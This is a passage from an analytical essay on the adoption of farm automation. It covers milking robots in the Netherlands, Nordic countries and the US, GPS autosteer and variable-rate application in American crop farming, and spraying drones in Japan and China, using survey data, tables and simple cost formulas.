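### A bad first decade

Two teachers and their students at a Dutch farm school milked a cow automatically in 1983, according to *Vallen en opstaan*, a history of the milking robot (Rijnsburger, 2020). Two companies showed prototypes in 1988 and hoped to start selling in 1990. The Dutch firms Prolion and Manus brought the first robot to market in 1992, and Lely, now one of the two largest manufacturers, followed in 1995.

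The early robots often could not find the teats. Prolion's robot used ultrasound to locate the right front teat and worked out the position of the others from there. After several failed attempts, it let the cow go unmilked. Mechanics had little experience with the complicated machines and took a long time to trace faults, and during a breakdown nobody milked the cows. Reliability was therefore much more urgent than it had been for tractors, because a farmer can delay ploughing by a day but not milking.

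Prolion's sales company and its Dutch distributor both went bankrupt in 2002, which left owners unsure whether they could get repairs. Within a few years, many wrote off machines that had cost €150,000 to €200,000 and either changed brand or went back to a parlour. Better teat detection, using a laser and camera, came too late to save Prolion's reputation.

The Netherlands had about 400 milking robots around 2000. The slowest year after that was 2004, when the total grew by only 80, but it grew by 640 in 2009. Growth averaged 445 a year from 2012 to 2015 and 225 a year from 2016 to 2019. A forecast fitted to the figures up to 2004 would have been far too low for the next ten years, and one fitted to the figures up to 2015 would have been too high for the years that followed.

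### More robots or fewer farms?

Rijnsburger attributes the later slowdown to farmers leaving the business and to old robots being traded in for new ones. One can check how much the closures matter using counts by KOM, a Dutch foundation that oversees the maintenance of milking equipment. The trade magazine Melkvee published the 2018 figures in *Populariteit melkrobot blijft toenemen* (2018) and the 2022 figures in *Voor het eerst meer melkrobotbedrijven dan visgraat melkstallen*. The latest figures come from Mons (2024), *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*. In a herringbone parlour, the most common older type, cows stand at an angle on either side of a pit.

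| Date | Farms with robots | All dairy farms | Adoption share (farms) | Herringbone parlours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | just over 4,000 | nearly 17,500 | 23% | over 6,500 |
| May 2022 | 4,723 | about 15,500 | 30% | 4,640 |
| 2023 | 4,729 | 14,239 | 33% | about 3,800 (March 2024) |

The 2022 total is an estimate from the number of systems of each type. The 2023 figure for robots is the total minus the 9,510 farms that Mons lists with conventional systems.

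Between May 2022 and the 2023 count, the number of farms with robots rose by six. The adoption share still rose by about three percentage points, because more than 1,000 other farms disappeared. The increase of six is a net figure. More than six farmers bought their first robot, but some farms that already had robots closed.

Over the longer period from 2018 to 2023, farm closures and new robots both raised the share of farms with robots. If the total had stayed at 17,500 farms, the share in 2023 would have been 27 percent instead of 33. Closures therefore account for about six of the ten percentage points gained, or five if one calculates their effect before adding the new robots. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the recorded shares imply a growth rate of about 0.1 a year and a 10-to-90 time of more than 40 years, much like the American tractor. With a constant number of farms, the growth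 rate would have been less than half that.

Closures raise the share only because farms without robots close more often. The number of herringbone parlours fell by about 2,700 while the number of farms with robots rose by about 700, so robots did not replace most of those parlours. A farmer who expects to retire without a successor has little reason to buy a machine that takes ten years or more to pay off. The closures have continued. *Melk van Nederlandse mpr-koe steeds dikker* (van Drie, 2025) reports that the number of Dutch herds in the national milk-recording scheme fell 3.5 percent in a year, to just under 11,100.

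The rise in the share does partly reflect a real change, however. Melkvee reports that the Netherlands lost 23 percent of its dairy farms between 2017 and 2024 but only 7.8 percent of its cows, so the remaining farms took over many of the animals. Some of those cows presumably moved from a parlour to a robot. But a forecaster who took the rising share to mean that more farmers were choosing robots would be wrong about the last few years.

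### Denmark and the Nordic countries

Larger Danish dairy farms have been slower to adopt milking robots. *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026), a count by the Danish farm advisory organization SEGES, covers the 1,762 herds in the country's milk-recording scheme on 15 July 2026. Robots milked 40 percent of these herds but 34 percent of the cows. The average herd had 236 cows on farms with robots and 313 on the others.

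The pattern was reversed in the Nordic countries as a whole at the end of 2020, when farms with robots made up 31 percent of farms but had 35 percent of the cows and produced 38 percent of the milk (van Dijk 2022, *Nordic region*). These figures imply that cows on farms with robots gave about 14 percent more milk than other cows, though rounding makes this estimate rough and the farms may differ in other ways. Norway had 2,453 farms with robots and 2,571 boxes, so nearly all of these farms had a single box. Having a small herd evidently doesn't prevent a farm from using robots if the herd is large enough to keep one box busy.

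Veeteelt's *Dertig jaar melkrobot* (2022) puts the number of milking robots worldwide at about 80,000, up from 800 in 2000. About half of those 800 were in the Netherlands. Manufacturers have therefore grown quickly by selling in more countries, even as adoption slowed in the Netherlands, where they started.

### Why American herds differ

American adoption is much lower, at 4 percent of farms in 2021. In 2016 adoption rose steadily with herd size, reaching 5 percent among farms with at least 500 cows. By 2021 it had risen from 3 to 13 percent among farms with 150 to 499 cows but fallen to 3 percent among the largest farms, while farms with fewer than 50 cows still had virtually none. The standard errors make changes within a single size group even less certain than the national change, so the fall among the largest farms may not be real.

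Labour costs explain most of the pattern. The table uses McFadden and Raff's averages for 2016 and 2021, in dollars per hundredweight of milk. Unpaid labour is the time of the farmer and family, valued at roughly what farmers earn in jobs off the farm.

| Herd size | Hired labour, no robots | Unpaid labour, no robots | All labour, no robots | All labour, with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 cows | $0.64 | $19.29 | $19.93 | too few farms |
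| 50–149 cows | $1.01 | $9.22 | $10.23 | $6.62 |
| 150–499 cows | $2.10 | $2.53 | $4.63 | $2.88 |
| 500 or more | $2.48 | $0.47 | $2.95 | $3.22 |

On the largest farms, all labour, not just milking, costs $2.95 per hundredweight of milk. A robot costs about the same, so it would barely pay for itself even if it eliminated every hour of work. These farms would also have to convert their existing parlours, which milk many cows at once, to make room for robots. On farms with more than about 350 cows, hired immigrants do virtually all the milking, so wages and immigration policy are central to the decision to buy robots.

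The smallest farms, by contrast, use a great deal of labour per hundredweight of milk, but pay cash for almost none of it. USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* gives this as the reason few of them buy robots. They also have too few cows to use a robot fully. On a farm with 34 cows, the average for this group, a robot would cost roughly $6.60 to $8.50 per hundredweight, while the farm spends only $0.64 per hundredweight on hired workers. The robot would save the family a lot of time, but saving unpaid labour would not free up cash for the loan payments.

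Mid-sized farms have enough cows to fill one or more boxes and enough labour to save. Among farms with 150 to 499 cows, those with robots spent $1.75 less per hundredweight on labour, and about half of the difference was in hired labour. The saving is less than a robot costs, but the robot also replaces a parlour that the farm would otherwise have to maintain and eventually renew. These are only averages, and part of the gap may have other causes. Among farms with 50 to 149 cows, for example, those with robots averaged 117 cows and the others 82, and larger herds need less labour per cow anyway.

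Manufacturers make a robotic carousel for very large herds, a rotating platform on which robotic arms milk many cows at once. An ordinary carousel in the United States needs four to six workers, while a robotic one usually needs one. The robotic version costs about $2 million for 1,200 cows, which is less per cow than boxes. It has been available since 2010, but probably fewer than ten American farms used one in 2024. Hired labour is still cheap enough that few large farms want to take the risk. If those workers became scarce, the large dairies would be somewhat like California's tomato growers in 1965, who already had a machine they could buy. The dairies would probably switch more slowly, though, because they would have to rebuild their parlours. McFadden and Raff expect robots to spread among the larger herds, partly because workers have become harder to find.

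American dairy cows have increasingly been kept on large farms, where box robots are least attractive. In 1987 half of the cows lived in herds of more than 80, and by 2017 half lived in herds of more than 1,300. Farm closures have raised the share of Dutch farms with robots. In the United States closures could also raise that share, while holding down the share of milk that robots collect.

### Does a milking robot pay?

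The American study by McFadden and Raff found that robots raise a dairy farm's net returns by $3.15 per hundredweight of milk, which is 13 percent of the milk price. Net returns are what remains of milk sales and other dairy income after all costs, including a wage for the family's unpaid work and a charge for land and machinery. The study's summary gives the gain as a 13 percent increase in net returns, but a percentage increase in a negative number means little, and American milk production has made money by this measure in only three years since 2000.

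McFadden and Raff first ran an ordinary regression on 2,253 survey responses from 2016 and 2021, controlling for state, year, herd size, costs and the farmer's age and education, among other things. Farms with robots earned $1.00 more per hundredweight, but the difference was not statistically significant. Farmers who choose to buy robots may also differ from those who don't in ways that no survey records. A better manager, for example, might be more likely to buy a robot and would also earn more without it.

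They therefore estimated two equations. The first predicts whether a farm has a robot from its acreage, its net worth, whether it has a parlour, and what it spends on labour and feed. The second relates net returns to that prediction instead of the farmer's actual choice, and adjusts for unobserved factors that affect both the choice and the returns. This raised the estimate from $1.00 to $3.15. The higher estimate is statistically significant, though the standard error on the underlying coefficient is about 40 percent of the coefficient's size.

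There are two reasons to be wary of the larger number. The first equation treats low labour costs as a cause of having a robot, but they may be a result, because a robot changes what a farm spends on labour. The second equation holds operating costs and overheads constant. McFadden and Raff did this on purpose, to isolate gains from higher output and revenue, but it leaves out both the labour that a robot saves and the price of the robot. Net returns per hundredweight are revenue minus costs, so a gain with costs held constant has to come from more revenue on each hundredweight. More milk per cow would mostly show up as lower costs. It is hard to see why a dairy would pay 13 percent extra for milk collected by a robot, so the estimate probably reflects some difference between the farms that the model does not capture.

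Earlier Dutch research found less benefit from robots. McFadden and Raff cite Bijl and colleagues (2007), who compared 62 farms and found no significant difference in margins between those with robots and those without, although farms with robots earned more per full-time worker. Steeneveld and colleagues (2012) found no difference in a sample of 400 farms. Salfer and colleagues (2017) simulated American farms with 120 and 240 cows and found that robots were the better choice, provided that milking took no more than 45 minutes of labour per robot each day, yields rose slightly, the robot lasted ten years and the farmer did not need a new building. Many farmers with old barns could not meet the last condition.

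The clearest gain from milking robots is more milk per cow. Among American farms with 50 to 149 cows, 71 percent of those with robots milked at least three times a day, compared with 2 percent of those without. The farms with robots produced 214 hundredweight of milk per cow a year, and the others produced 182. A third daily milking usually raises yields, but without a robot somebody has to be there to do it. Dutch farms show a smaller difference. Melkvee reports that cows on farms with robots gave about 250 kilograms more a year than cows on farms that milked twice a day.

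The evidence suggests that a milking robot roughly breaks even on a farm of the right size with a suitable barn, and loses money on many others.

### Why most farms still milk without one

A milking robot that roughly breaks even gives a farmer little reason to scrap a working parlour, so when farmers switch depends on when their parlours wear out. Dutch farmers installed, renovated or extended 915 of the 16,808 milking systems in use in 2019, according to Melkvee's *73 procent nieuwe melksystemen is robot*. At that pace, replacing them all would take about 18 years, and longer counting only new installations.

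Robots made up 73 percent of those 915 systems, and 79 percent of the 701 in a later count in Melkvee's *Melkrobot op plaats één van meest voorkomende melksystemen*. These shares overstate how many farms are switching to robots, partly because many buyers already had one. In Melkvee's *Vervanging oude melkrobots komt op stoom* (2019), KOM attributed a jump in sales mainly to the replacement of robots that were about 15 years old. The 2022 figures also appear to count each box separately, so a farm that bought two boxes counted twice, while a parlour counted once whatever its size. Robots were 218 of the 280 systems delivered in the first four months of 2022, or 78 percent. If the average robot buyer took two boxes, about 64 percent of buyers chose robots.

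Capital is another obstacle. The average Dutch herd has about 111 cows and would need two boxes, which at American prices cost $300,000 to $400,000 before any building work. ABN AMRO's *Liquiditeitsmonitor melkvee* (2026) estimates that the average Dutch dairy farm had €119,000 in liquid funds in mid-2026, €13,000 less than six months earlier. Most buyers therefore have to borrow, and they are more willing to do so when milk prices are high. Lely (2026) reported that its sales rose 18 percent in 2025, to just over €1 billion, and attributed the rise partly to strong milk prices. *Lely Surpasses €1 Billion as Dairy Robotics Demand Grows* (Daniel, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive expected a harder 2026 because of a milk surplus. In the United States, farmers with robots had an average net worth of $5.7 million, compared with $3.4 million for those without.

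Milking robots are less useful on farms that graze their cows, because the robots work best when they milk around the clock and grazing cows do not come in evenly through the day and night. Piet van Beek, a Dutch farmer in Rijnsburger's history, always kept some spare robot capacity for this reason. He could afford to because he bought his robots second-hand, including one from 1995 that still worked 25 years later. In the American data, 6 percent of farms with robots were organic, compared with 16 percent of those without. Organic farms must use pasture, but they also tend to be small, so grazing probably explains only part of the difference.

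Some farmers buy a robot mainly to escape the milking schedule. Before Jochems installed robots, his family milked three times a day for four hours at a time. USDA's accounts price unpaid work, but they value an hour of milking early on a Sunday the same as any other hour. Tse and colleagues (2023), whom McFadden and Raff cite, found that farmers' quality of life improved after they switched to robots. This would help explain why Dutch farmers bought hundreds of robots a year while researchers could find no gain in profit.

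How much free time farmers gain is less certain. On American farms with 50 to 149 cows, operators with robots worked 0.19 hours per hundredweight of milk, against 0.35 for those without. On farms with 150 to 499 cows, where robots are most common, operators with robots worked slightly more than the others, 0.088 hours against 0.063, but paid about half as much for hired labour. Some of these operators may have hired fewer people after installing robots and done the remaining work themselves.

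## The 1990s to 2026: satellite guidance and self-steering tractors

Autosteer spread much faster than milking robots. It went on sale in the late 1990s, about five years after the first robots, and within some twenty years American farmers were using it on most of the land planted with each major field crop. It was also a much smaller commitment. Installing a milking robot often means rebuilding part of the barn, and a breakdown leaves the cows unmilked. Farmers can add autosteer to a tractor they already own, and the driver can steer if it fails. Because the driver stayed in the cab, autosteer was easy to adopt but replaced very little labour.

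### How a tractor steers itself

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel time of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver turns the delay into a distance:

measured distance = true distance + c × clock error + other errors

Here c is the speed of light. The receiver's clock error is the same for every satellite, so there are four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them. The other errors come mostly from the atmosphere and from small inaccuracies in the satellites' broadcast orbits and clocks. They shift an ordinary receiver's calculated position by a few metres, which is accurate enough to find a field but not to steer between rows of corn 76 centimetres apart.

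Receivers near each other have almost the same errors, so a fixed receiver at a known point can measure the errors and send corrections to the tractor. McFadden and colleagues describe several grades of accuracy. Basic signals are free, equipment makers sell more accurate corrections by satellite, and the most accurate corrections come from a local ground station through real-time kinematic correction (RTK). An RTK receiver compares the radio waves it receives with those arriving at the station. The waves are about 19 centimetres long, and the receiver can measure a small fraction of one, so once it works out the number of whole waves, it can find its position to within a few centimetres. Farmers buy a station or subscribe to someone else's, and they lose this accuracy if the link to the station drops.

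The antenna usually sits on the cab roof, so the system also has to measure how far the tractor is leaning. If the antenna is three metres up, a 5-degree sideways lean shifts it by 26 centimetres.

The driver sets a first line across the field, and the computer adds parallel lines, each one implement's width from the last. Several times a second, it calculates how far the tractor is from the line and how far its heading is off, and it turns the front wheels accordingly. A simple version of the rule is:

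wheel angle = −(k₁ × sideways offset + k₂ × heading error)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how sharply the tractor responds. With the first term alone, the tractor would reach the line still pointing across it, overshoot, and weave down the field. The second term straightens the tractor as it reaches the line. The command goes to a valve in the hydraulic steering or, in many retrofit kits, to an electric motor that turns the steering wheel.

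This process does not detect a person in the tractor's path or a blocked planter, so the driver watches for both. In early systems, the driver also turned the tractor at the end of each row.

### May 2000 and the fall in prices

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a US military system that dates from 1978, and civilians have had some access since 1983. For years the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which could put a receiver off by up to 100 metres. President Bill Clinton ended this in early May 2000, and civilian receivers became roughly ten times more accurate overnight.

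Lightbars and autosteer were both already on sale before that night. The deliberate errors affected neighbouring receivers alike, so corrections removed most of them along with the natural ones. Without corrections, even the improved signal was metres off. The change probably made cheap receivers more useful and corrections easier to supply, which would have helped lightbars most. But a year later, farmers used guidance of any kind on only about one corn acre in twenty.

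Falling prices probably mattered more. In the early 2000s, a self-steering system accurate to a few centimetres commonly added several tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a tractor. In 2018, soybean farmers surveyed by USDA estimated that replacing their guidance equipment would cost $20,165 on average, plus $1,154 a year in fees. Cotton farmers' estimates averaged $25,168 in 2019. These figures seem to cover the whole farm, and large farms run several machines, so the price per tractor was presumably lower.

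The price has also become hard to see. McFadden and colleagues explain that tractor makers seldom offered such equipment in the 1990s, so farmers bought it separately at a catalogue price. Now most new machines come with the hardware built in, and farmers pay to unlock it. A farmer who needs a new tractor anyway only has to decide whether to activate autosteer.

### What the driver gains

People who steer by eye tend to overlap each pass with the last, to avoid leaving gaps. If an implement is W metres wide, the share of passes saved by cutting the overlap is:

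saving = 1 − (W − old overlap) / (W − new overlap)

A 12-metre implement with a 60-centimetre overlap covers 11.4 metres of new ground on each pass. If autosteer cuts the overlap to 10 centimetres, each pass covers 11.9 metres, and the farmer needs 4.2 percent fewer passes. Fuel use and hours fall by about that much, and so does the use of seed, fertilizer or pesticide if the implement is applying them.

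Autosteer also lengthens the working day. At dusk or in thick dust, a driver may not be able to see where the last pass ended, but neither condition weakens the satellite signal. The extra hours matter most during planting and harvest, when a farmer may have only a few dry days to cover the whole farm.

Farmers most often say they adopted autosteer to reduce fatigue. USDA Economic Research Service's *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024) reports that, in the 2023 ARMS, 64 percent of farms with autosteer gave this reason and 50 percent cited saving labour time.

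How much labour time guidance saves is less clear. McFadden and colleagues report that, in a sample of corn farms from ten Midwestern states, farmers with guidance worked 49 percent fewer hours per acre than those without. Autosteer can't have caused most of that difference, because farmers who use it tend to have bigger farms and wider machines, and removing overlaps saves only a few percent. An earlier study they cite, Schimmelpfennig (2016), found no significant difference in hours per bushel on corn farms in 2010. It estimated that guidance raised net returns by 1.5 percent.

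The driver can at least watch the planter instead of the row, which probably makes the work better as well as easier. Farm suppliers don't seem to expect automation in general to save much labour either. In the 2026 dealer survey described by CropLife (2026), about half the dealers thought automation would make their fertilizer and pesticide applications more accurate, but fewer than a third thought it would reduce the labour they needed.

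### The American record

Farmers used guidance on 5.3 percent of corn acres in 2001 and on 58.4 percent in 2016, a gain of about 3.5 percentage points a year. Variable-rate application rose much less over the same period. The table gives the latest ARMS shares for each crop. The guidance figures for the first four crops come from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Most row crop acreage is now managed using auto-steer and guidance systems*, and the rest come from McFadden and colleagues.

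| Crop | Year | Guidance (share of acres) | Variable-rate application (share of acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2016 | 58.4% | 37.4% |
| Winter wheat | 2017 | 55.9% | 18.8% |
| Soybeans | 2018 | 54.5% | 25.3% |
| Cotton | 2019 | 64.5% | 22.7% |
| Sorghum | 2019 | 72.9% | 13.9% |

The rows are not quite comparable. Before 2018, USDA counted a field as guided if the farmer used either a lightbar or autosteer. From 2018 it counted only autosteer, because few farmers still used lightbars. The figures for soybeans, cotton and sorghum cover only autosteer, but the early corn figures include both. Use of autosteer alone must have started rising later than the corn figures suggest, and it probably rose faster.

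The dealer survey reports lightbars and autosteer separately, at least for the dealers' own spraying and fertilizing machines. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer found that 5 percent of dealerships used autosteer in 2004, 53 percent in 2009 and 90 percent in 2019. Lightbar use was still at its peak in 2009, so many dealerships used both for some years. Lightbars gave farm businesses a cheap way to learn that satellite positioning worked, which may have encouraged them to buy autosteer.

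Dealers probably switched so quickly because they use their machines heavily. Those in the 2025 survey treated an average of 330,000 acres each, counting repeat applications. Few farms treat nearly that many, and at that scale a saving of even a dollar an acre would soon pay for the equipment.

The share of dealerships with autosteer then fell from 89 percent in 2023 to 74 percent in 2025. Probably few dealers removed it from their machines. The respondents change from survey to survey, and fewer dealers now seem to apply fertilizer or pesticide for customers, which is the work they use autosteer for. Between 2000 and 2019, the share that applied fertilizer or pesticide never fell below 78 percent, but in 2024 only 58 percent reported applying fertilizer.

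On farmers' own land, the dealers' estimates of guidance use rose from 60 percent of acres in 2017 to about three-quarters in 2021, and growth seems to have stopped there. CropLife reports that guidance was still in use on most acres in 2026, with little change. Use in these mostly Midwestern areas may therefore level off well below 100 percent. In a survey by the machinery maker CNH, 89 percent of 217 American and Canadian farmers used automatic guidance in May 2026, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *CNH Farmer Pulse Report Finds Precision Technology Is Becoming Essential* (2026). That is a share of farmers, not acres, and a small sample from a company that sells the equipment probably leaves out many farmers who don't use it.

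In USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), the share of farms using any precision practice fell from 27 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025. The survey question covers everything from GPS to electronic ear tags and milking robots, so the drop doesn't show that fewer farms use autosteer. Some of the state figures are also hard to believe. In two years, Tennessee's share fell from 31 percent to 12 and New Jersey's from 27 to 9. Low crop prices may have led some farmers to drop paid services, but there is little reason to think they went back to steering by hand.

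### Large farms first

Adoption rises steeply with farm size. The next table shows corn farms in 2016, using the size groups in McFadden and colleagues.

| Cropland on the farm | Farms with guidance | Farms with variable-rate application |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 acres | 10% | 8% |
| 200–460 acres | 18% | 12% |
| 460–890 acres | 35% | 19% |
| 890–1,725 acres | 53% | 35% |
| Over 1,725 acres | 73% | 43% |

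Farm size also explains much of the difference between crops, including cotton's large apparent lead over corn. Half of the cotton farms in the smallest size group had autosteer in 2019, but that group includes farms of up to 1,150 acres. Nearly the same share of corn farms of about that size had it in 2016.

Autosteer use rose just as sharply with farm size in the 2023 ARMS, from 9 percent of small crop farms to 52 percent of midsize and 70 percent of large ones. The USDA Economic Research Service classes a family farm as small if it takes in less than $350,000 a year. These farms make up 86 percent of American farms but have only 23 percent of the harvested cropland. Autosteer can therefore be used on most of the country's crops even if most farms don't use it.

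The simplest explanation is that the equipment costs about the same however many acres it covers. Spread over ten years, the $20,165 that soybean farmers reported comes to about $3,170 a year with fees, before interest. That is $2.87 an acre on a farm of 1,105 acres, roughly the midpoint for soybean land, and $15.85 an acre on a farm of 200. Suppose a farmer spends $200 an acre on seed, fertilizer, chemicals and fuel, and autosteer saves 4.2 percent of that, or $8.40. Autosteer would then cover its cost on farms larger than about 380 acres.

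If that is roughly right, many farms above the threshold size did not have guidance. Only about a third of corn farms with 460 to 890 acres had it in 2016. Economists found the same puzzle with tractors. The estimate may even understate the puzzle, because a small farm with one tractor would pay less than the average and the calculation leaves out the value of an easier day. The farmers may have had less overlap to eliminate than the example assumes, and many were probably waiting until they needed a new tractor.

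Adoption also varied with terrain. In 2018, farmers used autosteer on 45 percent of nearly flat soybean fields but only 26 percent of steep ones, although the sample of steep fields was small.

### Variable-rate application, the slow case

Equipment for variable-rate application went on sale in 1995, slightly before autosteer, and the same companies sold both to the same farmers. Soil differs within a field, so a uniform dose of fertilizer is too much in some places and too little in others. A farmer or adviser takes soil samples on a grid, often one for every 2.5 acres, and combines them with maps of past harvests to draw up a prescription, a map with a dose for each part of the field. The spreader then follows this map.

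Thirty years later, farmers still treat most acres at a single rate. Among the five crops in the ARMS table, sorghum had the highest share for guidance and the lowest for variable-rate application. Large farms are more likely to use either technology, so farm size can explain sorghum's high use of guidance but not its low use of variable-rate application.

It is unclear whether use of variable-rate technology is now falling. In CropLife's 2026 survey, dealers reported fewer acres with variable-rate seeding, and variable-rate fertilizer still on less than half of acres. Precision soil sampling has fallen to about half. Dealers' estimate for variable-rate fertilizer fell from 51 percent of acres in 2021 to 43 percent in 2025, but that is about the same as the 44 percent they estimated in 2020. The 2021 respondents probably worked in more advanced areas, because estimates for guidance, yield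 monitors and lime also jumped that year.

The evidence from the dealers' own businesses is stronger. The share offering variable-rate fertilizer fell from 89 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2026. The true fall is probably larger, because the 2020 figure is a percentage of all dealers, while the 2026 figure leaves out those who don't spread fertilizer for customers. Of the dealers who still offer the service, CropLife reports that 64 percent said in 2026 that soil sampling and variable-rate fertilizer were still profitable.

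### Is it the data and the skill?

The usual explanation is that autosteer works as soon as the farmer switches it on, while variable-rate application requires data, skill and judgement. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer write that guidance needs little information beyond GPS coordinates, whereas a good variable-rate prescription may draw on soil tests, yield maps and images of the crop.

The spread of section control suggests that changing the dose was not what slowed variable-rate application. Section control shuts off individual nozzles or planter rows when they pass over ground already covered. It is mechanically much like variable-rate application, since it changes the dose from place to place, but it needs only a record of where the machine has been, not agronomic judgement. It went on sale in 2003, eight years after variable-rate equipment. By 2019, farmers used it on 41 percent of cotton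 acres and 45 percent of sorghum acres, well ahead of variable-rate application on both. Dealers estimated that farmers used sprayer section control on 60 percent of acres in 2025.

Missing equipment does not explain the gap either. The ARMS figures on technology combinations show that farmers used variable-rate application without guidance on only about 2 percent of cotton acres and 4 percent of corn acres. So nearly everyone who varied the dose had guidance, but many other farmers used guidance without varying the dose. On cotton land with guidance, farmers varied the dose on only about 30 percent of acres. Variable-rate equipment was not expensive. Soybean farmers reported paying an average premium of $5,630 for it, about a quarter of the cost of replacing their guidance systems.

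Still, farmers who lack the skills can pay someone else to do the work, so a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. Dealers in the 2025 survey spread 78 percent of the fertilizer they sold, and many also take the samples and write the prescriptions. In a Nebraska survey that McFadden and colleagues cite, farmers paid only an extra $1.52 an acre to have dry fertilizer spread at a variable rate, and $1.91 for liquid.

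Dealers cite money more often than skill when explaining what holds their customers back from precision farming. In 2025, 55 percent blamed pressure on farm incomes, and 36 percent agreed that the services cost many customers more than they were worth. Another 32 percent said that customers lacked confidence in the recommendations, and 31 percent said that working with the information took too much time. These are the opinions of people who sell the services, and they cover precision farming as a whole, not just variable-rate application. But they suggest that doubts about the return deter farmers at least as much as the work of handling the data.

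The two explanations fit together better than they seem to, because a small error in the dose costs very little. Near the best dose, yields hardly respond to a bit more or less fertilizer, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error:

loss per acre = k × (dose − best dose)²

Suppose that half of a field needs 140 pounds of nitrogen an acre, the other half needs 180, and k is $0.01. A farmer who spreads 160 pounds everywhere is 20 pounds off everywhere and loses $4 an acre. A variable rate could save at most that $4, and only if the recommendations were perfect. If they are typically 15 pounds off, the farmer loses $2.25 and saves only $1.75, about what the Nebraska farmers paid for the spreading alone, and if they are 20 pounds off, the farmer saves nothing.

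Poor information therefore eliminates a small gain, and in a fairly uniform field there is little to gain even with good information. Autosteer, by contrast, saves the full cost of the second pass on every strip the farmer would otherwise cover twice, and nobody has to estimate what the soil needs.

The recommendations do seem to be a weak point. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer write that some fertilizer recommendations are decades old, and that the industry is far from making full use of its yield maps. For twenty years, dealers have reported slightly more acres with precision soil sampling than with variable-rate fertilizer, so some farmers pay for the data but don't act on it.

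Information and management also seem to cost far more than spreading the fertilizer. In 2021, USDA's Conservation Stewardship Program paid farmers an average of $15.44 an acre to use precision technology to keep fertilizer out of rivers and lakes. The payment covered the full estimated cost of the practice, excluding equipment. A farmer who only wanted to save fertilizer could presumably spend less, but would still struggle to recover the cost from a saving of a few dollars.

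Measured profits do less to explain the difference. Schimmelpfennig estimated that variable-rate application raised net returns by 1.1 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for guidance. The two differ more clearly in how soon the farmer notices the benefit. A driver with autosteer feels less tired on the first evening. Farmers who adopted variable-rate application most often did so to cut spending on inputs, a reason 62 percent gave in 2023. But they need careful comparisons over several seasons to tell whether spending less on fertilizer has reduced their yield.

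RFD News' *Purdue Long-Term Farm Study Finds Precision Ag ROI Not Guaranteed Across Operations* reports similar results from Kansas, where Chad Fiechter of Purdue University tracked how efficiently farms generated revenue over 20 years. He found no direct link between bundles of precision technologies and better efficiency. Guidance showed clearer gains, while variable-rate application and soil sampling took time to learn.

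If the need for judgement is what slows variable-rate application, the practice should spread faster once a machine can supply that judgement. Some new sprayers use cameras to recognize weeds and spray only those, without needing samples or a prescription. Dealers estimated that variable-rate pesticide application of all kinds rose from 6 percent of acres in 2023 to 15 percent in 2025, while every other variable-rate use was flat or falling. But camera sprayers were used on only 5 percent of acres in 2025, and a third of the dealers who offered them in 2026 were losing money on the service.

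## 2015 to 2026: crop-spraying drones

Spraying drones have spread faster than any other farm robot, measured by number of machines. Farmers in China had more than 300,000 of them in 2025, about ten years after cheap models went on sale, while the world had about 80,000 milking robots after thirty years. But a drone costs far less than a milking robot, wears out sooner and still needs somebody at the edge of the field. The figures for the area that drones treat are much less reliable than the counts of machines.

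### Japan's unmanned helicopters

Japanese farmers were flying unmanned aircraft over their rice decades earlier. Yamaha Motor introduced its industrial unmanned helicopter in 1987. It weighs about 100 kilograms, flies three or four metres above the crop by remote control, and can treat a hectare in about five minutes.

The Japanese agriculture ministry's *無人航空機による農薬散布を巡る動向について* (2018) shows that unmanned helicopters treated about 10,000 hectares of rice in 1991, 470,000 in 2003 and 930,000 in 2013, around the peak. Like most spraying figures, these count a field again each time it is sprayed. The area treated took about 15 years to grow from 10% to 90% of that peak.

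Piloted helicopters had done much of this work before. They sprayed 1.7 million hectares of rice in 1989, but houses spread among the fields and made wide-area spraying difficult. By 2003 they treated less rice than unmanned helicopters did, and by 2017 they had almost disappeared. The unmanned helicopters never took over more than about half of the area that the piloted ones had lost.

### What the drone does by itself

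A spraying drone is a battery-powered aircraft with several propellers, a tank and a pump. The operator marks the edges of the field and any obstacles on a screen, and the software lays out parallel passes, much as autosteer does for a tractor. The drone then flies the route, measuring its height above the crop. Height matters because the propellers push air down, which carries the droplets into the plants, but if the drone flies too high, the wind blows the droplets elsewhere.

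The drone also adjusts the pump to its speed, so that each square metre gets the same dose:

flow = dose × spray width × speed / 10,000

The Japanese ministry's 2018 guidance for small drones gave a height of 2 metres, a width of 3 to 4 metres and a standard speed of 15 kilometres an hour, or 250 metres a minute. At that speed and a width of 4 metres, a drone covers a tenth of a hectare a minute, so a dose of 10 litres a hectare needs a flow of 1 litre a minute. If the drone slows to half speed, the pump has to halve its flow to keep the dose the same.

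Many models can also detect obstacles and stop or fly around them, but thin wires are hard to detect. Handa city's *電線の位置は確認しましたか？*, a warning to operators, states that about 70 percent of the drone accidents reported to Japan's transport ministry in fiscal 2024 happened during pesticide spraying, many of them when drones hit wires.

The flying is automatic, but people check the site, mix the pesticide, refill the tank, change batteries and watch the flight. A battery lasts about 15 minutes on the model that Miyazaki prefecture tested, so at the speed above the crew has to change it at least once every 1.5 hectares. When Japan's agriculture ministry (2024) asked in late 2022 which new farm technologies were needed, the most common request was for a drone that could spray a large area in one flight. In the United States, Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer found that the average dealer's drone crew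 in 2024 had 2.2 workers and 1.4 drones.

The spray also doesn't penetrate deep into a crop well. In rice trials, Kumamoto prefecture's *普通期水稲におけるトビイロウンカ対象薬剤のドローン散布による薬剤成分の付着量および防除効果* (2024) found that the base of the plants, where a major rice pest called the brown planthopper lives, received 20 to 70 percent as much insecticide from drones as from ground sprayers. Drones controlled the pest as well as hand spraying did if farmers had also treated the seedlings before planting.

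### China's two totals

China Daily (2026) quotes an official count of more than 300,000 farm drones in 2025, covering more than 30.7 million hectares a year. It also cites a white paper by the newspaper Farmers' Daily and DJI, the Shenzhen company that leads the market, which puts the area at more than 173 million hectares in 2024. That is over five times the official area, even though it is for an earlier year.

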